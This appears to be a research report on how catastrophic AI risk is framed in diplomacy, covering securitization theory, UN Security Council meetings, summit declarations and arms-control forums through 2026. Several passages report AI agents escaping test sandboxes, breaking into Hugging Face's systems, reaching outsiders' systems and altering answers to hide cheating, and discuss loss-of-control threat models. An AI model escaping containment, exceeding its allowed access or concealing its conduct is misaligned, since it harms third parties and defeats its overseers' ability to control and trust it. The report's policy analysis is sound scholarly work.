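# How catastrophic risk from advanced AI is framed in international security and arms-control policy

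## What the terms mean and where states discuss AI risk

Since 2023, governments, the United Nations and the heads of AI companies have described advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a possible cause of catastrophe, and sometimes of human extinction. Many of them compare it with nuclear weapons. Some officials and scholars think AI endangers all states alike, while others think the real danger is falling behind a rival. Critics of both views say the talk of catastrophe is overblown or distracts from harm AI is already doing. People also disagree about whether such language has affected what states agree, or fail to agree, in negotiations. The vocabulary for these arguments comes mostly from communication research and international relations.

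### Frames

A frame is a way of describing an issue that implies what the danger is, what needs protection and how to respond. In *Framing*, a much-cited article in communication research, Entman (1993) described framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more noticeable, so that a particular problem, cause, moral judgment and remedy come to seem natural. Entman's example was American news coverage during the Cold War. Reporters presented a civil war abroad as a problem, named communist rebels as its source, condemned their aggression and commended American support for the other side. Omissions can matter as much, since most readers do not supply a cause or remedy that a text leaves out.

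Suppose attackers use an AI system to break into and shut down a hospital network. The police will probably describe a crime by a gang with better tools than it used to have. On this view, the hospital and its patients need protection, and the response is to patch the software, arrest the attackers and perhaps make AI companies check who their customers are. A defense ministry that traces the gang to a foreign intelligence service may describe the same event as a hostile act by a rival. Now the nation needs protection, and sanctions, retaliation or a faster AI program at home seem sensible. Or suppose investigators find evidence in the logs that nobody ordered the attack, and that the AI system broke in by itself while carrying out some innocent task. Someone who takes this as a sign that AI is escaping control will see a danger to everyone, including the rival's citizens, and will want governments,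 including the rival's, to agree on limits.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a briefing for policymakers, the Federation of American Scientists makes a similar comparison of how people with different views of AI would see the threat of cyberattacks. People who consider AI mostly hype would call the threat overrated. Those who see AI as a powerful but "normal" technology, which people and institutions adopt over decades, would expect defensive tools to spread and make the problem manageable. Those who expect superintelligence, meaning systems vastly more capable than humans, would fear attacks beyond human control in the near future and want radical changes to regulation. Some differences in wording therefore reflect disagreement about how the technology will develop.

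Wording can affect people's choices even when the facts stay the same. Entman describes an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600, one with a certain result and the other a gamble. Seventy-two percent chose the certain program when it was described as saving 200 people, but 22 percent chose it when the same outcome was described as 400 deaths. Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone. The experiment is only a partial parallel for AI, because the two descriptions of the disease program were equivalent, whereas the three descriptions of the hospital attack make different factual claims, and an investigation could show that one of them is wrong.

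### Kinds of risk

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as mass death or the collapse of essential systems, from which humanity could still recover. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future. Usage varies. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk and counts several million deaths as enough for a catastrophe. Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, puts the collapse of civilization at the lower end of existential threats, although survivors might rebuild. The difference matters in diplomacy because a government can sign a text about catastrophic harm without conceding that extinction is a serious possibility.

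The cause of a disaster matters as well as its size, because different causes call for different remedies. Misuse means that somebody intends the harm, as when a terrorist group uses an AI model to help make a biological weapon. In an accident, nobody intends the harm, but a system fails or its operators make a mistake. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. It may begin by accident, but it differs from an ordinary system failure. Chin notes that a model can do harm by failing at something people want or by succeeding at something they do not want, and a system that evades its operators would be succeeding. Chin lists customer checks and tighter security around models as remedies for misuse, and clearer accountability and study of past failures as remedies for unintended harm. These measures would be of little use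 once a system had begun to resist correction.

Official texts often combine these causes. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the first AI summit in November 2023, covers catastrophic harm "either deliberate or unintentional" in one sentence. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI puts cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers under the single heading of "systemic risks." Such broad wording is useful to diplomats because governments that fear different things can all sign it.

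Translation adds another difficulty, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from enemies). In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) measured how much more often than chance other words appeared within about 15 words of "safety" or *anquan* in policy texts from 2023 to 2025. The word with the strongest association was "health" in the EU's texts, "robustness" in American texts, and "stability" in Chinese texts. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three powers use the same words for different things, and that coordination fails because of this more than because of any clash of values. The word counts support the first claim better than the second. The European texts include the AI Act, which regulates AI much as other laws regulate products, and a law of that type would put "safety" near "health"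 regardless of what European diplomats meant by the word.

### Securitization

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), and their approach is called the Copenhagen School. Its central idea is that calling something a security matter is an act, much like making a promise.

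In *Security and the Environment*, Floyd explains that securitization begins when a powerful speaker (the securitizing actor) argues that a danger threatens the existence of something (the referent object) and that only immediate action will save it. This argument is called a securitizing move, and it succeeds only if an audience accepts it. The issue then leaves normal politics, and the actor may set aside rules that would otherwise apply. E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, a textbook introduction, gives France as an example of a successful move. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, President François Hollande declared that the country was at war, described the Islamic State group as a threat to the whole world, and ordered a state of emergency that gave the security forces controversial new powers. The theory leaves open how real a threat is, so describing AI as securitized does not imply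 that its dangers are imaginary.

Scholars disagree about what counts as successful securitization. Stritzel (2007), in *Towards a Theory of Securitization*, objects that researchers often cannot tell which audience matters or when it has been persuaded, and doubts that the model fits a dictatorship. International talks make the problem worse, because a delegate in Geneva addresses other delegations, a ministry at home, allies and the press, any of whom may be unmoved. Floyd argues instead that securitization exists when the relevant actor changes its behavior and cites the threat as the reason. This test is easier to apply to diplomacy, since conduct is easier to observe than persuasion. On Floyd's account, the Clinton administration adopted the language of environmental security in the 1990s without matching it in practice, and gained more from that language than the American people did.

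Macrosecuritization is securitization on behalf of humanity as a whole rather than one state. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, developed the idea to correct the Copenhagen School's focus on states and similar groups. The school had focused on such groups because they readily see one another as threats, while someone who speaks for the whole world has trouble finding an audience. Early in the history of the atomic bomb, for example, leading scientists and many politicians called for international control of atomic energy, but according to *Macrosecuritisation Failure and Technological Lock-in*, an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, Harry Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. National and global protection can also coincide. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization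 of Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a state that requires its AI developers to limit what their models can do in biology. The state may act purely for its own safety, but it makes other countries safer too.

A government can treat AI as a security matter without naming an enemy. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish a logic of threat from a logic of risk. The logic of threat concerns direct harm to something valued and justifies secrecy and unconstrained action, while the logic of risk concerns conditions that could lead to harm and calls for precautions and safety margins. A government that sees AI as a threat from an adversary is drawn toward denying that adversary chips or outpacing its laboratories. Managing AI as a risk leads toward testing, reporting and routine regulation, which several governments can adopt without much trust in one another.

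The word "threat" does not reliably indicate which logic a text follows. Chin avoids the term "threat modeling" because it implies that someone is doing the threatening. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, however, classify one statement as threat-based even though it describes very high stakes and no adversary. The one-sentence statement, issued in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

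### The forums and their decision rules

How many governments must accept a frame depends on where they meet. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is the UN treaty whose parties discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. REAIM is a series of intergovernmental summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which began in The Hague in 2023. The broader AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England later that year.

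| Forum | Who takes part | How it decides | Force of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | 15 states, including five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States | Nine votes in favor and no veto from a permanent member | Can bind all UN members |
| UN General Assembly | All 193 UN members | Majority vote; two-thirds on important questions | Recommendations |
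| First Committee (the Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security) | All 193 UN members | Simple majority | Draft resolutions for the full Assembly |
| CCW | 128 parties | Consensus | Protocols that bind the states that accept them, or non-binding texts |
| AI summits | Governments that the host invites, along with companies and others | Each government chooses whether to endorse the text | Voluntary |
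| REAIM | Governments, along with companies and researchers | Each government chooses whether to endorse the text | Voluntary |
| Bilateral talks | Two governments | Both must agree | Anything from a joint statement to a treaty |

The CCW decides by consensus, so a single objection can stop a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority at the November 2026 review conference backed negotiations on a binding protocol. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate," and by the end of the final night the text had the parties "elaborate" an instrument instead. Løvold favors a treaty and criticizes the outcome, but the legal news service JURIST reports the same result in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026): two more years of expert work, with the choice between a binding and a non-binding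 text put off until the drafting ends. A campaign group had counted 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one.

States can get around such a block by majority vote. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria prevented consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and within a week its supporters took the text to the General Assembly and won the vote. But a majority vote cannot bind a state that does not join the treaty, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

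### What would count as an effect

In this report, a frame affected a negotiation if it changed at least one of four outcomes. The first is which states take part, and whether the most important powers are among them. The second is coverage, since a text on military AI may include or leave out nuclear command, intelligence work or systems still in development. The third is legal force, which ranges from that of a chairman's summary to that of a treaty. The fourth is verification, meaning whether parties to an agreement have a way to check that the others are keeping it. Even a binding text may lack verification. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons program after joining.

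Negotiators trade the strength of a commitment against the number of states that sign it, because softer legal language may keep a major power in the talks.

Wording and outcomes may change together without the wording being the cause. An election can replace a government's speechwriters and the people who instruct its negotiators in the same month. In the 25 American texts that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined, threat language came mostly from the first Trump administration and risk language was more common under Biden, though they call the pattern inconclusive. If a treaty had stalled or advanced over those years, the change of president could have caused both the new vocabulary and the new negotiating position. It helps to find cases where the language changed but the government did not, or where one government used the same language in two forums and got different results. Floyd's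 test also helps because it depends on whether officials gave the danger as their reason for acting, although officials sometimes cite a danger because it persuades people, whatever their private motives.

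## How catastrophic risk entered official statements, 2023 to 2026

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop the methods modern AI uses, and the heads of three leading companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. They signed as individuals, so the statement committed no state. The warning could matter in diplomacy only if a government took it up and persuaded others to endorse it.

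Within days of the warning, British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that ministers were looking at it carefully, and in June he announced that the UK would host a summit on AI safety later that year. In July the UK also held the presidency of the UN Security Council, which rotates monthly among members and lets the holder pick a subject for a high-profile meeting.

### The Security Council's first meeting on AI

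James Cleverly, the British foreign secretary, chaired the UN Security Council's first formal meeting on AI on July 18, 2023. According to Reuters' *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023), he told members that AI would "fundamentally alter every aspect of human life" and called for global governance because AI "knows no borders." That argument isn't specific to catastrophic risk, since it applies equally to lesser cross-border harms such as online fraud. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, came closer to the May statement when he told the Council that AI's own creators had warned of catastrophic and existential risks, though he attributed the warning to them and did not make it himself.

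Other permanent members had different concerns. China's ambassador said AI should not become a "runaway horse," a common Chinese image for something out of control, and wanted the UN to coordinate the rules. The United States warned governments against using AI to censor or repress people, a danger of deliberate misuse rather than loss of control. Russia's deputy ambassador doubted that the Council should be discussing AI at all and said experts in specialized forums needed years to work on it. The meeting ended without an agreed text.

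### The wording of the Bletchley Declaration

Hosting the summit gave the UK a better chance of securing a written statement, since it chose the guests and drafted the text. The first of the summit's published objectives was a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. In the weeks before the summit, Downing Street officials discussed a communiqué with their counterparts in other capitals, including Washington and Beijing, and pressed them to accept that such models could cause catastrophic harm. On October 26 Sunak quoted the extinction statement in a speech in London. He then told listeners not to lose sleep over the risk and said some experts thought it would never happen.

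Six days later, the governments at Bletchley Park published *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories warned that the most powerful abilities of frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm," whether or not anyone intended it. The words "existential," "extinction" and "humanity" do not appear in the declaration. Some later accounts wrongly say that the signatories recognized an existential risk.

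The drafters were also careful to leave open who would suffer the harm and on what scale. They mentioned loss of control only as "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent," after intentional misuse, and the signatories singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology for special concern. Press accounts were less careful. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) reported that the countries had all agreed AI was a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity, but the statement had applied that description only to certain capabilities of certain models.

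Governments that doubted the warnings of catastrophe could still sign the Bletchley Declaration because it also addressed other concerns. The paragraph before the one on frontier models covers bias, privacy, transparency and fairness, and the signatories called all of these issues "critically important." Elsewhere they welcomed help for developing countries to build AI capacity, endorsed a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation, and accepted that approaches could differ according to national circumstances. The drafting record is not public, so outsiders can only guess which passages persuaded which governments to sign.

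Representatives of 28 countries and the European Union accepted the Bletchley Declaration, including the United States, China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. New Zealand joined a year later. Russia is not a signatory. The commitments were mild. The signatories resolved to cooperate on frontier risks to "identify, understand and as appropriate act," but they set no thresholds, deadlines or means of verification. The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, continued the work, but fewer leaders put their names to its declaration. They represented ten countries and the EU, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

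The UK arguably passes Floyd's test of securitization, which is based on conduct. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament records that the government launched an AI Safety Institute to test models, and that Bengio would lead a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and dangers of frontier AI. But testing and literature reviews fall far short of the exceptional measures that the Copenhagen School had in mind.

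### The Council in 2024 and 2025

*Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a forecast from the nonprofit Security Council Report, lists the Council's meetings on AI and who convened them. The UK called the first formal meeting, and the United States called the second seventeen months later, in December 2024. In between, some members hosted informal meetings, including one on hate speech and disinformation. Whether the Council heard about catastrophic risk therefore depended heavily on which member held the presidency that month and whom it invited.

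For the meeting of December 19, 2024, the Biden administration brought in Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and one of the best-known critics of extinction warnings. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, spoke about exclusion. *China's envoy* (Zhang, 2024) reports that he told members AI was "not a cake for a small group of people" and that China opposed "discriminatory barriers." He was probably referring to American controls on the export of advanced chips to China, which were by then two years old.

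South Korea chose AI again as the topic for the Security Council's meeting on September 24, 2025. President Lee Jae Myung presided, and Bengio was among the briefers. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), a machine transcript, records the briefings. Bengio described three dangers: a concentration of economic, political or military power in a few hands, malicious use, and AI systems that do not share their makers' aims. In the extreme case, he said, AI could operate irreversibly outside anyone's control, "putting humanity as a whole at risk." He asked members to plan for such outcomes "even if their probability is small." He also said that agreements between states that distrust each other would need new verification technology, as nuclear agreements had.

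Guterres spoke just before Bengio and did not use the word "existential." His four priorities were human control over the use of force, coherent regulation, reliable information in conflicts, and help for countries that lack AI capacity. When he said that humanity's fate "cannot be left to an algorithm," he was talking about weapons. The third briefer, Yejin Choi of Stanford, was concerned that a few companies in a few countries build the most advanced models, and called for smaller systems that more people could afford to develop. Lee repeated Hinton's comparison of AI to a tiger cub that may grow up to be a companion or eat its owner.

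The UN's press summary, *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It'*, blurred these differences. It says the speakers as a group warned that the misuse or weaponization of AI could pose an existential threat to humanity, whereas Bengio had linked danger on that scale to machines escaping control. A reader of the summary would think of armies and terrorists, and would probably look to arms control or policing for a remedy.

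The governments differed more over who should act. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes Michael Kratsios, White House science adviser in the second Trump administration, as saying that the United States would "totally reject" centralized international control of AI. But China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, said the world urgently needed a consensus on global governance, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025). Three months later Slovenia, whose term on the Council was ending, issued a joint statement on AI and international security with the support of France, Denmark and Greece, so four of the Council's fifteen members backed it. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes the statement as recognizing significant risks from irresponsible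 use of the technology.

### September 2026

A year later, the speakers could cite actual incidents. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. Anthropic had also disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached outsiders' systems during tests. The UN's new scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, published an account of the July break-in just as the General Assembly opened.

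On September 12 Amodei published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown in frontier development, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. President Trump said claims that AI might threaten human existence were false. Asked about Trump's remark, UN spokesman Stéphane Dujarric said the risks were very real and needed attention now, according to a Russian-language Vesti.az report, *ООН*, that cites the news agency TASS.

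On September 16 Guterres went further than he had in the Council a year before, naming runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities as "three existential threats" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). This put loss of control near the top of the UN's public agenda. But inequality will not cause human extinction, so Guterres was evidently using "existential" to mean the gravest problems of the age. The phrase is therefore not proof that the UN expects AI to wipe people out.

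A week later, on September 23, France used its presidency to hold the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France had to explain why this was the Council's business, and according to the Center on International Cooperation, it argued that AI spreads expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons. That argument is about misuse, which fits the Council's long-standing concerns with terrorism and proliferation better than loss of human control does.

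Bengio's tone had changed most. The year before, he had asked members to prepare for outcomes that might be improbable. Now he told them that the dangers were "real and imminent," and that agents had escaped containment, mounted coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide cheating. According to Stanciuc, he knew that many people saw the companies' warnings as marketing, and replied that independent experts had validated the evidence. He rejected the companies' argument that competition traps them, saying that the race was a product of their own choices and that they could slow down. He wanted governments to license frontier AI, agree on a common definition of an AI incident, and report incidents through a shared system.

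The company heads made conditional versions of the same claim. Amodei said AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it poorly, and Altman said humanity "could lose control of the future to AI." The remedies they proposed, as reported in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), overlapped a good deal. Altman asked for common standards to measure capabilities and assess risks, quick reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments and critical infrastructure operators to share warnings. He also said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed common tests for misuse and loss of control, and ways for states to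 verify one another's commitments.

Clément Delangue of Hugging Face warned against fear-based narratives and science-fiction imagery, even though his company was the victim of the July break-in. He said the greatest danger was "asymmetry," where attackers have powerful AI and defenders do not, or where only a few companies and countries have it. He called for open-source tools and for companies to disclose full records of what their agents do. Delangue took the break-in as evidence that a few firms have too much control over AI, while Bengio, speaking at the same event, cited it as a sign that AI is slipping out of control.

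Among the governments, the UK accepted the warning most completely. Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, said the companies were telling the world that it could not leave it to them to prevent disaster, and "we cannot ignore them because they are right." *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Miliband promised to put AI at the center of the G20 when the UK takes over its presidency in 2027, with the aim of creating a single set of global safety standards. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and to HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and called for international regulation.

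At the Council, Kratsios said that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to build new structures of global governance. He offered allies and partners a share in the technology's benefits. He was also one of the few speakers to use the word "superintelligence," which Trump had used in praise of AI the day before. The administration thus shares the companies' expectation that AI will be enormously powerful but draws the opposite conclusion about what to do. In the remarks that Borenstein and Peltz quote, Kratsios opposed the proposed remedy but did not address whether the danger was real.

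China and Russia both endorsed human control or safety in general terms but differed over institutions. China's Fu Cong called for solidarity and for giving development and security equal weight (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) describes the Chinese position as a call for shared global governance. Russia's deputy ambassador said that reducing AI's risks meant first of all keeping its functions under human control, but that each state should decide on those controls for itself. At a meeting where three company heads had just spoken, he also said that any dialogue should be inclusive, based on consensus and strictly between governments.

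Russia's mission was blunter about its motives. It argued that because Western countries predominate in the Council, they were likely to impose a self-interested approach that entrenched their lead in AI at the expense of more inclusive forums. The Russian legal news agency РАПСИ reported the statement in *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026). Russia had also objected to the Council as the venue in 2023, before the Hugging Face break-in and before the company heads came to plead for rules. Its view of the venue seems not to have changed, despite three years of increasingly alarming language.

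The accounts of the day mention speeches but no resolution or agreed statement. France had called a briefing, where members hear experts and respond, and two permanent members opposed the Council's taking charge, so there was little to draft.

### Guterres's speech of November 24

Two months later Guterres returned to the Council for a debate on resolving conflicts in a time of rapid technological change. He named a different set of three dangers, which Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) lists as the use of AI on the battlefield, the spread of falsehoods, and an uncontrolled race driven by profit and geopolitical rivalry. The list did not include runaway AI, which he had called an existential threat in September. He partly blamed the race for a scramble for energy, water and minerals that inflames tensions between countries. He used the word "catastrophe"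 only for the possible integration of AI into nuclear command systems.

Guterres may have fitted his words to the occasion, a debate about war and mediation. His proposals support this reading, because several would also make sense as responses to loss of control. He asked states to agree on basic standards for frontier AI, on shared ways to assess and check its risks, and on suitable safeguards. He also wanted a multilateral framework with independent oversight, and legal accountability for AI companies like that of aircraft and drug makers. He repeated his call for a treaty on autonomous weapons. A government could accept most of these proposals without believing that AI will ever escape human control, which is perhaps why he presented them as he did.

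### Speeches, declarations and binding texts

Some official speeches now describe the risk from AI in about the strongest terms possible. The UN secretary-general has called runaway AI an existential threat, and a British foreign secretary has told the Security Council that the company heads' warnings are right. Interest in AI has spread more widely than this language. The Center on International Cooperation notes that 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's 2026 debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. That count doesn't show how many speakers feared catastrophe, and the UN's own account of the debate mentions accountability and fair access alongside control.

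Joint declarations lag well behind individual statements. The Bletchley sentence of 2023 appears to be as far as the United States and China have gone together in a text with many signatories, and its strongest word is "catastrophic." The Security Council's own joint declarations, called presidential statements, need the agreement of all fifteen members. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported that one on terrorism, including militants' use of AI and drones, was due for adoption on September 11, 2026, after tense talks, partly over new language about technology. Members found that language hard to agree on even though every government has an interest in stopping terrorists.

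Binding texts contain very little about catastrophic risk from AI. The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to the Bletchley wording, since its drafters copied the phrase about "unintended issues of control" into a recital, a part of the preamble that guides interpretation but imposes no duties. The Act's duties concern "systemic risk" and fall on companies. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a treaty, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In early December 2026 the Security Council adopted a resolution on protecting hospitals in war zones, a subject far from AI escaping control, with the United States and Russia abstaining. It was the Council's first resolution on the humanitarian effects of new military technology, according to Massoud (2026), in *UN adopts resolution to protect hospitals in war zones*.

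The Council could in principle go much further. Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, it can find that something threatens the peace, which allows it to impose sanctions or even authorize force. It has never made such a finding about runaway AI, but doing so on behalf of all countries would be close to a textbook case of macrosecuritization. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* lists what Article 39 means for AI among the questions that members have barely explored, and doubts that the permanent members could agree even on a dedicated committee.

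The same paper argues that the speeches still matter, because states can create customary international law without signing anything if they repeat a principle for long enough and come to treat it as law. Its example is "meaningful human control," a phrase used mostly about weapons. The argument has some force there because so many governments repeat the phrase. It is weaker for loss of control over frontier AI, where governments do not agree on the duty or on who should enforce it. A state is also generally exempt from a customary rule if it objects openly and consistently while the rule is forming, and the United States has told the Council two years in a row that it will not accept global governance of AI.

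## The case for treating advanced AI as a shared danger to humanity

When Bengio told the Security Council that AI could endanger all of humanity, he spoke for many scientists, campaigners and governments, and the heads of the leading AI companies partly agree with him. These people differ over how likely a catastrophe is and how drastic the remedy should be, but most would accept some version of this argument:

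1. Frontier AI may help people kill on a mass scale, or may escape human control.
2. The harm would cross borders.
3. No state can prevent it alone.
4. Competition pushes developers to take risks they would rather avoid.
5. States therefore need to agree on limits before the harm occurs.

The first premise is only that these things may happen. Barnett and Scher (2025), of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go much further in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They argue that companies are on course to build superintelligence with little understanding of how their systems work and no reliable way to steer them. If that continues, they expect humans to lose control and probably die out. Someone who thinks the odds are far lower can still accept the premise, because people insure against unlikely disasters when the loss would be large enough.

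The second and third premises are the least controversial. A new virus travels with its carriers, and anyone who obtains an AI model can copy it across the internet, so a state that regulates its own developers strictly is still exposed to risks from developers elsewhere. Six governments and ten companies accepted both premises in Paris on November 9, 2026, in the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). It describes the risks as "inherently global" and says that no state, company or international organization can manage all of them alone. Campaigners draw the same conclusion. The director of PauseAI's British branch says that no serious advocate wants Britain to shut down its AI industry unilaterally.

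Most of the evidence for the fourth premise comes from the companies themselves. Semafor reports that Amodei and Hassabis both said in 2026 that a slower pace would be safer but that they could not slow down on their own. In July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed that statement. In September he said no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Mitchell, 2026, *OpenAI scientist urges slowdown on AI race amid safety fears*).

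The companies have an interest in this premise, since it shifts some of the blame for their risks onto their rivals. OpenAI also slowed its frontier work over safety concerns in August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI needs to hit pause*). Because the slowdown came after the break-in, it is poor evidence that companies will stop in time. But it suggests that a leading company can slow down alone, as Bengio told the Council.

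Loss of control is the most important part of the argument. If misuse were the only danger, a single dominant state might deal with it by keeping the best models away from terrorists. Barnett and Scher consider a plan in which the US government races ahead and takes control of AI development worldwide, and they rate its risk of misuse as low but its risk of loss of control as high. A government that wins the race is no safer than the losers if it can't control what it has built, so even the strongest state has a reason to want limits.

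Governments dispute the fifth premise most. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," and rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). A government could accept the first four premises and still doubt that its rivals would keep an agreement, or prefer to win the AI race first and write the rules afterward. Scientists argue more about the first premise, especially how likely loss of control is.

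### Why the wording matters to those who use it

People who hold this view think that milder language would leave AI safety to technical ministries and standards bodies, because presidents rarely deal with product standards but usually do deal with dangers to the whole population. Some heads of government have taken up the subject. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on September 21, carries the names of the president of the European Commission and of leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore.

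That text is milder, however, than the warnings that preceded it. The leaders wrote of "serious risks to safety and security" and of AI systems that had recently gotten around safeguards and into real-world systems, but they did not mention catastrophe or extinction. Perhaps the alarming language of the previous months drew their attention to the subject, and they then chose words that more governments could sign. The break-in at Hugging Face might also have been enough to draw their attention without those warnings.

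In the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), the centre's director, Thomas Greminger, argues that a shared perception of threat may be enough for even strategic rivals to negotiate, because no responsible country wants to unleash a catastrophe. He supports a proposed Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk, under which states would agree on definitions, minimum safeguards and a collective response. He cites precedents including protection of the ozone layer and recent UN treaties on cybercrime and the oceans. These show that divided governments can cooperate, but none required a great power to hold back a technology that it expected to decide its military and economic position.

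Finally, the language offers a reason to act before anyone has died. *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) draws on the German philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued in 1979 that people find it easier to identify the evils they must avoid than the goods they want to achieve. On this view, imagining the worst helps people find out what needs protection. Kritski and Almeida fear what people will do with AI in war, and they dismiss the idea of machines deciding to exterminate humanity as a fantasy. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on the most contested part of the first premise.

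### Cooper's "AI equivalent of Hiroshima"

On July 6, 2026, Yvette Cooper, then the British foreign secretary, argued for early action on AI in *Britain's place in the new world order* (2026), an essay for the London think tank Chatham House. She wrote that international agreement on nuclear technology came only after Hiroshima had shown the world its power. "We cannot afford to wait for an AI equivalent of Hiroshima before we act," she added (quoted in The Next Web's *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' and calls for global rules*, 2026).

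Cooper's remarks, as quoted in GMX's *Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper warns AI poses 'Hiroshima' threat without global rules*, are about misuse. She recalled that after 1945 people had asked what would happen if the bomb "fell into the wrong hands," and in an interview with the *Guardian* she spoke of state-backed criminals, extremists and terrorists. Some of the coverage made this sound like a warning about human survival. The GMX article, for example, described a "'Hiroshima'-style threat to humanity."

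Cooper wanted Britain to use its "convening power" to build a consensus on safety (quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), and hoped to do so with countries such as China and the United States (Nasz Dziennik, *Apel o globalne reguły w sprawie AI*, 2026). But she also wrote that Britain should no longer expect the United States to play its old role in the world, and The Next Web pointed out that shared rules are hardest to reach when Washington is pulling back. The Next Web also saw a domestic motive, since Labour politicians were then positioning themselves for a likely change of prime minister.

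Her successors kept the ambition, and in September Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. That same week, Britain, the United States, China, France, Japan and India were all missing from the Finnish and Norwegian call, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Britain may have stayed out so that it could pursue its own negotiation more freely. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that the presidency gives Britain a chance to lead on preventing loss of control, but only if it can bring in the United States and China.

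### Fear and earlier arms control

Cooper's history gets the order of events right but leaves out how long agreement took. Kritski and Almeida claim more broadly that fear of nuclear catastrophe helped build public support for arms control, but they do not trace how any particular treaty came about.

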